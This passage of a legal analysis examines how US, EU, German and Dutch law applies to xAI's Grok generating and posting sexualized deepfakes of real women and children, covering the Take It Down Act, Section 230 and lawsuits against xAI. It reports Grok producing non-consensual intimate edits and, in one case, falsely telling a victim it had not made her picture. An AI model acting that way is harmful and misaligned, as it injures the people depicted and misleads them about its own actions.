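The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier federal law. An image qualifies if it shows uncovered genitals, a pubic area, an anus or a woman's nipples, according to Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*. Some other sexual images also qualify. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who has drafted model laws on this kind of abuse, said in Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* in mid-2025 that she had insisted on covering certain images involving bodily fluids, because harassers often used them and many definitions of pornography missed them.

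A picture of someone in a bikini usually falls outside the Act's definition of an intimate image. In CyberScoop's *'Elon Musk is playing with fire'*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said that a nude picture may meet the definition but a bikini picture may not. The article suggests that women whom Grok put in bikinis or lingerie could rely on the ban on digital forgeries instead. That looks like a mistake, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image. The removal duty uses the same definition, so the typical Grok edit from January probably falls outside both the ban and the removal duty.

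Even for nude images, the law professor Alexandra Yelderman told Molander, in *Undressing the Law*, only that they "might run afoul" of the Act.

### How a removal request works

A victim must make her request in writing and include her signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, and a way to contact her. Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies".

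Only the person in the image, or someone she has authorized, can make this request. Anyone else can report the image under X's own rules, but that report doesn't trigger the 48-hour deadline.

The woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" about a Grok picture on January 5 would not have triggered the removal deadline either, even if the duty had been in force. Her post had no signature or contact details, and she had not used a removal process. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* warns that victims who appeal to the chatbot could also end up having to sue in a court of Musk's choosing, presumably because anyone who uses Grok may have accepted the company's terms.

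The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC advises platforms to let people file a request directly from the image, accept requests from people without an account, and give each request a tracking number. Victims do not have to report duplicates.

Hash matching can find identical copies of the picture a woman has reported. But if a second stranger asks Grok for a slightly different edit of the same photograph, the result is a new image, and she has to file a new request. Her original photograph also stays on the site unless she deletes it, so anyone can ask Grok for another edit.

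### Public posts, private chats and AI characters

The Act's removal duty applies when Grok's own account posts a nude picture of a real woman on X. The duty depends on whether the image appeared on a covered platform without her consent, not on who made or posted it. A covered platform is a website, app or other online service that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". That test applies to the service as a whole and not to each image on it, so the duty covers a Grok picture even if the picture is not user-generated.

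The Act works best when a user makes an image with Grok and then posts it from a personal account. The user has plainly published it, and X must remove it on request.

It is much less certain whether the duty covers images made in private chats. It applies to images "published on the covered platform", and the Act does not define "publish". In ordinary English, a company hasn't published a picture it shows only to the person who ordered it. Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, also found it unclear whether the duty extends to images people make in private. The FTC's guidance lists messages among the places where intimate images might appear, which helps the victims' case a little. But a message normally goes to another person, while a chatbot's answer goes back to the user who asked.

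A woman can't ask a company to remove a picture she doesn't know about, and this practical obstacle is bigger than the legal one.

It is also unclear whether the separate Grok app is a covered platform. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Take It Down Act*, conclude that the definition appears to apply service by service. If so, X's status does not carry over to the app, which is mainly a chatbot. They add that nobody yet knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". The company's contract classifies Grok's answers as "User Content", which could support treating the app as a covered platform, but a private conversation with a chatbot hardly resembles a forum.

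A service also qualifies as a covered platform if it publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. This definition would be hard to use against the owner of a general chatbot, but the FTC could more easily use it against a site that exists to undress people in photos.

The Act does very little about characters and templates that the company itself designs. It covers only images, so nothing a chatbot character writes can break it, however sexual the text or young the user. Meta's celebrity chatbots did send intimate pictures to Reuters' testers, but in private chats, which raises the same question about publication. If a template produces nude pictures of real people, each victim can have her own picture removed from the platform, but the Act does not require the platform to remove the template.

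### Could the company be the publisher?

Suppose the stranger in the opening example had asked for a nude picture and Grok had posted one. The company's own account would then have published the picture, at the stranger's request.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the Justice Department could charge the company. CyberScoop reported in January that the law's criminal part would let prosecutors pursue only the individuals who prompt Grok, not the company or Musk. Ms. Magazine also read it as applying to individuals who post images, not to the platforms that distribute them. That reading suits an ordinary host, but it fits Grok less well because the company runs the account that posts the images.

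The Act's wording is broader than either reading. It applies to "any person", and federal law normally counts a company as a person. Franks saw a plausible argument for prosecuting Grok itself, but only if the law treats Grok as a person, which she expected to be "complicated". Charging the company would avoid this problem.

In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that companies run a much clearer risk of liability for AI images than for text, and that Section 230 does not protect them from federal criminal law. But in *Grok is undressing children*, she called companies' liability for AI-altered images of real children "uncharted territory".

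Knowledge would be the hardest thing to prove, because software doesn't know anything in the legal sense and Grok posted pictures too quickly for an employee to look at each one. On a strict reading of "knowingly", someone at the company would have to know about a particular image and publish it anyway. It would then be almost impossible to prosecute a company over a fully automated account, because nobody looks at the images. A looser reading would require only that managers knew Grok was regularly posting nude pictures of real people without their consent and let it continue. Courts also sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge.

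Prosecutors who favored the looser reading would have some evidence. X's safety teams had reportedly warned management more than once that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, and French officials complained publicly on January 2. But a warning that a tool could make such images is weaker than proof that it was publishing them. Many of the complaints were also about bikini pictures, which probably don't count.

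A victim's report would be better evidence, since it notifies the company of a specific image. The company could still reply that it had published the image before the report arrived, and that failing to remove an image is different from publishing it.

Congress also extended an older defense in communications law to the new crime. That defense protects companies that only connect people to networks they don't control, so it would be little help to a company that runs both the AI and the site.

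No charges against X or xAI under the Act had become public by early December 2026. The first person convicted under it was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio. According to Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026), he used more than 120 AI tools to make sexual images of minors and of women who had not consented, and spread them online. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also seized websites in June that it said had published forged nude images of women.

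### 321,600 images before the first deadline

In early January, Grok's account was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Genevieve Oh's analysis, which Bloomberg Law reported. If the removal duty had already applied and a woman had filed a valid request about one of those images, Grok would have posted about 321,600 more at that rate (6,700 × 48) before X's 48-hour deadline to remove hers.

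Oh measured only one 24-hour period, so the figure of 321,600 images assumes that the pace held for a second day. Not all of the images would have been unlawful, because many would have shown people in swimwear or underwear, and some may have shown invented people or users who had asked for edits of themselves. If 1% had met the Act's definition, the women shown would have had to find and report 3,216 images.

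If X had removed all 3,216 images within 48 hours of each report, it would have complied fully with the removal duty and owed no fine under that part of the Act for having posted them.

A shorter deadline would help the woman who files the request but would barely reduce the number of images Grok posts. If X had only one hour to respond, Grok could still post 6,700 more images in that time. The deadline also runs from when the platform receives the request, not from when the image appears. X quickly notifies a woman when Grok replies to her post, but if she sleeps through the first eight hours, the image can stay up for 56 hours without X missing its deadline.

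### What happened to people who asked

Most of the evidence about removing Grok's images dates from before May 19, 2026. In January, neither X nor xAI had a formal system for ordinary users to request removal, according to Gizmodo's *Here's When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon*. Users could apparently only report a post for breaking X's rules.

Many people who asked X to remove Grok's images did not succeed. Ms. Magazine reported that requests had apparently gone unanswered, citing Ashley St. Clair as an example. Radzat-Lockwood wrote in a law review post that many victims considered X's process "ineffective at best", and that some images were still circulating after the people in them had reported them several times. X had faced similar complaints before. According to Spitfire News, a 17-year-old Marvel actress said in 2024 that her team could not get sexually explicit deepfakes of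 her removed from the site.

These accounts show that some victims reported images repeatedly without success. They come from people who had trouble and spoke about it, or from writers who looked for such people, so they aren't evidence of how often X removed a picture promptly.

It is harder to say whether the new duty has helped. Meta told Feiner that it had been complying for several months before the deadline, but that is the company's own assessment. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to publish how many requests they receive under the Act, how many they comply with, and why they refuse the rest. Without this information, outsiders have to rely on individual complaints.

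The sexualized images that WIRED found through public Grok links in June were online after the duty took effect. This doesn't prove that xAI broke the law, since the people in those images may never have filed a request, and many may not have known that the links existed. The Act relies on victims to find such images and request their removal, but in this case xAI removed the links after WIRED's review.

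Removing an image from one platform also doesn't remove copies on others. The stepfather in the Wyoming lawsuit allegedly shared and traded his Grok images on other social media sites, as Techdirt reported.

If xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children only the original photograph in February 2026, as the lawsuit alleges, the omission could have hindered the search for copies as well as the police investigation. The center and other platforms need a generated image, or at least its digital fingerprint, to find copies of it, because a fingerprint of the original would not match the altered versions. The FTC encourages platforms to share fingerprints of removed images with two services that help other platforms block them. StopNCII handles images of adults, and the national center runs a service for images of minors that, like the Act, is called Take It Down. The Act does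 not require platforms to share fingerprints with either service.

### The objection that platforms will remove too much

Free-speech groups opposed the removal duty from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported protecting victims but preferred to rely on existing laws. It argued that the law gives powerful people a new way to force platforms to remove lawful speech they don't like. President Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, "because nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

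The incentives in the Act give this objection some force. A platform that misses the deadline risks a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, but one that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful is protected from liability, even if the image proves lawful. Because platforms have only 48 hours to investigate, deleting the image is usually the safest response to a doubtful request. The Act doesn't give the person who posted the image a chance to object, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request.

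*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the criminal part of the Act also has a constitutional problem. That part covers some nude images of minors that existing law on child sexual abuse material does not, and to do so it abandons limits that have kept that law constitutional.

Supporters of the removal duty can answer that it is much narrower than Trump's remark suggests. It applies only to intimate images, so a platform can refuse a request to delete a hostile article or an ordinary photograph of a politician. Requesters must sign their requests and provide contact details, which should discourage some false claims. The FTC can act only against a platform that fails to "reasonably comply", and refusing an obviously invalid request would be reasonable.

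The duty also has value for victims. Pfefferkorn shares the worry about abuse, but she and her colleagues have interviewed victims of nudification, many of whom feared that the images would follow them into college, jobs and relationships. She hopes that a reliable way to get images removed will ease that fear.

This answer is convincing when the picture shows no nudity, because a moderator can quickly see that the Act doesn't apply. It is weaker for lawful nudity, such as consensual pornography or sex education, because a moderator can't tell from the image what the people in it consented to. Franks, who has campaigned against image abuse for years, told Feiner she worried the government would use the law against sexual education materials and LGBTQ expression.

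A mistaken removal usually does less damage when the platform's own AI posted the image than when a user did. X would be deleting a post from its own account, and the user who asked for the image could request another. But some of these images may be political satire, and removing them would delete a joke the user came up with.

### The FTC's warnings and what has followed

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on May 19 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to submit them. A week earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 major companies, including X, Meta, TikTok and Reddit, to remind them of the deadline.

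On May 20, the FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 websites that offer nudification tools. These letters are the best available clue to how the agency would treat an AI feature. In the letter template the FTC (2026) published, agency staff say they have "reason to believe" the site is a covered platform. They don't specify which part of the definition it meets, and they note that the letter is not a formal finding. Still, they evidently think a tool for making images can be a covered platform, which would help anyone trying to apply the Act to Grok's app.

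The violation they identified was that the sites gave victims no process for requesting removal. A nudification site could correct that by adding a form and removing whatever people report, while continuing to make fake nude images of people. The letter does warn the sites that other laws may apply to them.

The FTC also enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It used the ban in 2018 against Emp Media, which it accused of disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without their consent. The Take It Down Act leaves this ban intact, so the FTC could try to use it against a company whose AI makes such images, without waiting for a victim to request removal.

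In September the agency published advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). It also scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (FTC, 2026). By early December, it did not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act, but less than seven months had passed, and FTC investigations often take longer.

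Franks doubts that the FTC will ever use the law against the largest companies. X, Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Snap all supported it, and she suspects this is because they don't expect it to be enforced against them. Trump has also removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, which gives the White House more control over whom the agency pursues, according to CyberScoop. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, questioned in comments to Gizmodo whether the fines are large enough to make companies build better systems, or whether companies will pay them and change nothing.

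A victim can't enforce the removal duty herself, because Congress let only the FTC enforce it. Radzat-Lockwood suggests that she, or a state attorney general, could instead sue a company for ignoring a removal request, arguing that ignoring it is an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The company would probably respond that Section 230 protects it.

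## Is the company the author of the content or only its host?

Section 230 would block many of the lawsuits over Grok's images if a court decided the images came from users. Its central provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a stranger writes a lie about a woman and posts it on X, she can sue the stranger but not X, because the information came from someone else. X has no such protection if one of its employees writes the lie for the company's account.

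The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". One item can therefore have several providers, so a court could hold the user responsible for a picture and still find that the company helped create it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains why AI output fits this definition badly. The user starts the exchange but doesn't write the answer, and the developer builds the model but doesn't choose the particular answer. The model is not a legal person, so a court has to name the user, the company or both as the provider.

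### The material contribution test

To decide whether a service is responsible "in part" for content, courts ask whether it materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. A literal reading of "in part" would strip every platform of protection, since all of them add something to a post, if only its layout. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2008.

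The website matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from set answers. Two housing groups argued that this broke laws against discrimination. The judges found that the website had helped develop the answers by requiring them, so it had no protection for that part of each profile. It kept its protection for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", even when users wrote discriminatory demands there, because it had not asked for them.

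The judges also gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a statement that a named person did not steal an artwork, because the deletion turns a harmless message into a libel.

The box in which the stranger typed the bikini request is much like the comments box, since X didn't tell anyone what to ask for. But the picture is more like the message without "not", since the photograph was harmless until Grok changed it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the stranger asked for the change, while the website in the judges' example deleted the word on its own.

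How much the AI adds also matters. If a user types a racist sentence and tells Grok to repeat it, the words are still the user's. If Grok brightens a photograph, it adds nothing unlawful. But to replace a woman's clothes with a bikini, it has to invent skin and a body shape that the photograph didn't show, and she objects to those additions.

The test concerns who created the content, so the name on the post matters less. If a user saves a picture generated by Grok and uploads it from a personal account, the company still helped make it, though X may be unable to recognize the picture as Grok's.

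X Corp. could also argue that it only hosts the pictures and that xAI, a legally separate Musk company, is the "other" provider. A court would then have to decide whether to look past that separation to the corporate group that designed and ran the feature.

### Co-creator or neutral tool?

An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that generative AI makes companies content creators. Companies may reply that a model only rearranges other people's material. In response, the article cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and that this doesn't excuse them when the result is defamatory.

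Former congressman Chris Cox, who helped draft Section 230, agrees that the law would not protect the company behind a chatbot, Brown reports in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling, that AI produces content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

xAI holds the opposite view, and called Grok a "neutral tool" in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood. The best version of this argument is that Grok handles a request for a bikini in the same way as a request for a hat. A bikini picture is usually lawful if the woman has agreed to it. What makes it unlawful is that she hasn't, and the stranger who chose her is responsible for that.

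Appeals courts have protected platforms from liability for neutral tools before. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases, cites two decisions from 2019. In *Force v. Facebook*, the Second Circuit protected Facebook from liability for algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the Ninth Circuit protected a social network's operator from liability for its group recommendations and notifications. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to keep extending Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to rule out immunity for AI output, but it stalled after Senator Ted Cruz objected.

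The argument is weaker for Grok than for those algorithms, which selected or delivered material that other people had made. xAI's design choices may also have contributed directly to the nudity. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Berger Montague filed for a woman suing xAI, alleges that the "spicy" mode almost always undressed women, even when the user had not asked for it. If so, the user of that mode was not the only source of what made the picture unlawful. The ordinary bikini edit is a closer case because the user did ask for it, but the co-creator argument still looks stronger.

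### A ruling on Meta's AI-generated ads

The closest precedent concerns advertising. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, discusses *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. Scammers had promoted cheap Chinese stocks so they could sell their own shares at inflated prices. The investors who sued alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for ads.

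On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without "the inspiration from the scammers", but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads. He found that the scammers alone had chosen the false claims and that Meta's tools for spreading them were content neutral.

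If another judge applied this reasoning to the bikini example, the stranger would be in the scammers' position and xAI in Meta's. xAI's position would arguably be worse than Meta's, because Grok's own account also posted the picture. But Seeborg was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume the investors' allegations were true, and no other judge has to follow him. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider reluctance to apply Section 230 to generative AI, "at least at the motion to dismiss stage".

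Courts have sometimes reached similar results in cases that didn't involve AI. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp, a data company, was a provider of the dossiers it sold because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance because of that choice. Goldman finds this too superficial an answer to the problem of when a machine "knows" something. But if other judges adopted Seeborg's reasoning, xAI would find it harder to claim that it didn't know what its automated account was posting.

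The investors still lost in June, when Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements about stocks. Their argument that Meta had helped write the ads brought the case within that bar. Securities law won't affect women suing over Grok's pictures, but they too must prove every part of their claims after getting past Section 230.

### The class action over pictures of adults

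The woman in Berger Montague's complaint lives in South Carolina and is suing as Jane Doe. She posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on January 2, 2026, and found the next morning that Grok had posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini. Nothing on the picture marked it as fake. She says X at first refused to remove it and took it down only on the third day, after she had reported it repeatedly and more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images.

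Doe sued X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC on January 23. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in sexualized or revealing deepfakes without their consent. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and the commercial use of her likeness.

If the likeness claim succeeds, California law entitles each victim to at least $750 plus any profits from the use of their likeness, so 10,000 victims would receive at least $7.5 million. But Doe would have to show that xAI used people's likenesses to sell Grok, and the company could reply that it sold an editing tool and that users chose the faces. Section 230's exception for intellectual property wouldn't help Doe with this California claim, because the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal law.

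To win a defamation claim, she must show that viewers would take the picture as a true record of her. That may be difficult when the picture appears under Grok's name, below the request for it. This would be easier to show if someone copied the picture without the thread.

The case now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One is a New Jersey man who found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph he had posted. Another is a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to sexualize childhood photographs of her. Nobody shared the resulting images on X, so her claim depends on xAI's part in making them. Section 230 is about publishing, so it does not easily apply to a claim about creating images that the company never posted.

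In July, Judge P. Casey Pitts allowed the plaintiffs to keep using pseudonyms, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI also asked him to pause the case because of related criminal proceedings and to transfer it to Texas. Law360 reported that both requests failed on September 28.

### Lawsuits over images of children

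*Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp*, the Tennessee plaintiffs' case from March, concerns images made from photographs of real children. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from a generator that could make such material, including by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. In those apps, xAI is only the developer, so it can hardly say that it was merely hosting users' posts.

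An amended complaint added two plaintiffs, including the woman in the Wyoming case, and a second defendant, Stability AI, which publishes image models that others can download and run. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability trained its models on abuse images and released the models without adequate safeguards, and that separate nudification apps were built on them.

Another proposed class action, filed in California in August, alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then uses them to train it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove that, Section 230 would give xAI little protection against this part of her claim, because the company would have chosen the training material itself. No court has tested the allegation.

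### Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations. She also alleges that xAI failed to remove the images after public and private requests. Like Doe, she argues that Grok is a defective product.

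So far, the case has mostly been about which court should hear it. In January, a federal judge in New York denied St. Clair's motion for emergency relief but told xAI to show why the court shouldn't grant it. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July, the judge had ordered the transfer and refused to pause it while St. Clair asked the Second Circuit to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI's own lawsuit against her was already before Judge O'Connor in Texas.

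By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on Section 230 in any of these lawsuits against xAI. The known rulings concern emergency relief, names, timing and location.

### Suing over the design of the product

Doe's first claim alleges that the company sold a dangerous product, rather than that it published a bad picture, so it avoids much of the argument over who wrote or posted what. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defective design even if it took care, and even if the injured person was a bystander.

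The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021. Parents argued that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. The court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because Snap could have met its duty to design a safer product without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

Doe's lawyers say xAI could have made Grok safer by filtering requests and finished pictures, stopping it from posting deepfakes in public, or letting it delete its own posts when the person shown asked. Under California law, a court can weigh a design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. Rivals' products are useful evidence of feasibility. Michigan Public reported in July, six months after the surge, that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a request to put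 a woman in a bikini when NPR tested them. Because of the gap in time, this doesn't prove what was standard in December 2025.

The lawyers also plead, in the alternative, that Grok has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it didn't come out as its maker intended. If xAI replies that it never designed Grok to undress people, the lawyers can then argue that Grok departed from its design.

The product claims have two main weaknesses. Product liability law developed around physical injury and property damage, while Doe alleges distress, lost time and harm to her reputation. xAI can also argue that Grok is a service, not a product, or that the alleged defect is the content of its pictures. The argument about content is harder to make against the claim that Grok posted automatically in public, since xAI could have changed that feature without judging the content of any picture.

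In May 2025, a Florida judge allowed Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed, treating the company's app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

### The First Amendment defense

Even if Section 230 doesn't protect xAI, the company could argue that the Constitution does. It has made a free-speech argument in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In lawsuits brought by victims, it could argue that a court order or damages award would punish expression.

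This defense is in tension with Section 230 immunity, because if Grok's pictures are xAI's own expression, they are hardly information from "another" provider. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It treated an algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar claims based on them, but it did not decide whether TikTok was liable. xAI could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to express themselves with Grok. It could also plead both defenses as alternatives, as defendants often do.

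The First Amendment gives no general protection to defamation or to sexual images that identify real children. A bikini picture of an adult is a harder case because a judge would have to weigh the woman's privacy and control over her likeness against the value of the expression. A private person targeted by a stranger should have a stronger claim than a politician depicted in an obvious satire.

In the Character.AI case, the judge said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. A free-speech defense may be stronger for pictures, which courts have long treated as expression.

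### Are platform rules a promise?

The *Bouck* investors also argued that by banning scam ads in its terms, Meta had promised to keep them off its platforms. Seeborg disagreed and found the clause "much more naturally read" as a duty of Meta's users. He treated any wording about Meta's own efforts as only an aspiration. On that reasoning, X's ban on non-consensual nudity would not by itself give a woman a contract claim against X if Grok posted such a picture of her.

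Virginia and Oregon rely on more specific statements in their November lawsuits, which allege that X Corp. and its sister companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. The companies made those statements themselves, so Section 230 should be a weak defense to that part of the case. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for each willful violation at $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total would depend on how the courts count violations.

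### The hosting exemption in Europe

EU law also distinguishes a host from an author, but it gives the host less protection than US law does. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a service that stores information provided by its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it learns of the content, it must remove it quickly or lose the exemption. In the United States, Section 230 usually protects a host from civil claims even after someone has told it about a harmful post. If courts in both places treated Grok's pictures as user content, a woman whose complaint X ignored would have a better chance of holding X liable in the EU.

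A host also loses the exemption if it plays an active part that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice said that an online marketplace would lose the exemption by helping sellers optimize the presentation of their offers or by promoting them. The preamble to the Digital Services Act goes further and excludes from the exemption information that the service itself provides. A picture that Grok generates and posts from the company's account fits that exclusion well. A company can't change the meaning of EU law by labeling such output "User Content" in a contract.

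The best argument for treating the company as only a host is that the system makes the picture automatically at a user's request, without any employee seeing it. EU courts have often treated purely technical and automatic processing as neutral. But that idea developed for systems that store or sort what users supply, and Grok supplies much of the picture itself.

### German rulings on Grok and Google

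A Hamburg court has ruled that a post by Grok was xAI's own statement. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account replied to a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly relied on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group, which denied receiving any. The regional court's order of September 23 forbade xAI to repeat the claim and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

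xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to support the claim. The judges held that the company had to answer for the account because it operated it, and that it had made the statements its own by presenting them there. They also rejected the idea that readers discount a post because AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so readers would give them particular weight.

The order is a preliminary injunction with only a few paragraphs of reasoning. It concerns a false statement, not an image, and doesn't cover the hosting exemption. Still, its reasoning fits the bikini replies closely, because the account that posted the false statement also posted them. It fits less well when a user makes a picture with X's newer photo editor, since that picture appears under the user's name.

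In May 2026, a Munich court treated Google similarly. A publisher had found that if people searched for its name with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above the search results, linked the publisher to fraud. The summary had mixed in information about other companies. Google's search box also suggested that search phrase when someone typed the publisher's name.

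Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) attributed the AI's answers to Google and banned most of the claims the publisher had challenged. According to DW, the judges considered the summary a new statement because the AI had evaluated and organized the results in its own words. Google's point that readers could check the links did not persuade them.

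The Munich court also noted that Article 6 allows judges to order a service to stop a violation even when the service is exempt from liability. A victim who mainly wants the pictures to stop may therefore not need to prove that the company is their author.

### The Amsterdam ban

A court in the Netherlands has applied this kind of order to Grok's images. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes how Offlimits, a Dutch center that helps victims of online abuse, brought urgent proceedings against X and xAI. On March 26, 2026, the court forbade Grok and X to generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands, or abuse images of children (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The ban also covers making and spreading such images within the country.

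xAI had argued that only the users who wrote the prompts were liable. The court replied that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable alongside the users, according to Tech Policy Press. The court also held xAI and X's Irish company responsible under data protection law, because their system processed pictures of identifiable people. In *Russmedia*, a judgment of December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a platform can't use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under that law.

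## What does the EU Digital Services Act require when a platform adds its own AI?

The Digital Services Act sets out when a host is liable and also gives online services a long list of duties. Regulators can fine a company for neglecting these duties even if no court ever decides whether the hosting exemption covers Grok's pictures. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates and supervises. X, Facebook and Instagram are all designated.

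The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its articles deals specifically with a platform's own AI. Whether a duty covers Grok depends on how the article that imposes it describes the material or the risk.

### Duties built around users' posts

Article 14 requires a company to publish the restrictions it places on the use of its service and to apply them "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner". If Article 14 covered Grok, a woman could argue that X breaks the Act by enforcing its ban on non-consensual nudity against users but not against its own account.

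A company that is strict with users and lenient with its own AI doesn't clearly breach Article 14 of the Act, which governs how X treats its users. In the text that the Council of the EU published, the restrictions concern "information provided by the recipients of the service", and a recipient is a person or company that uses the service. The Act's definition of content moderation has the same limit.

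X's terms offer a way around this by treating Grok's outputs as the user's content. X would struggle to rely on that wording against a victim and reject it before a regulator. But if the picture is the user's content, enforcing the rules fairly means penalizing the user who asked for it, while Grok would continue to operate as before.

Article 16 is more useful to victims. It requires hosting services to let anyone report a specific item they consider illegal, whoever made it, so a report about one of Grok's posts should count. It is broader than the US Take It Down Act because a friend or a charity can file the report without the victim's authorization, and because the item can be anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, including text. The company must confirm that it received the report, decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the person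 who filed it the outcome. Article 20 then gives that person at least six months to challenge a refusal through the platform's complaint system, and the company can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software.

Article 16 sets no deadline in hours. It covers only illegal content, so it doesn't apply to a bikini edit that breaks X's rules but is legal. Each report also concerns one item at a known web address, so it doesn't affect the next picture Grok makes.

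Article 17 requires a company to give reasons when it removes a user's post, makes it less visible or suspends the account. Because the rule protects people from arbitrary moderation, it makes little sense for a company's own AI. If X deleted a picture from Grok's account, it would have to explain the decision to itself or its sister company. The stranger who requested the picture could demand reasons if X suspended their account over it. The woman in the picture has no right to an explanation under Article 17, although Article 16 entitles her to hear what X decided about her own report.

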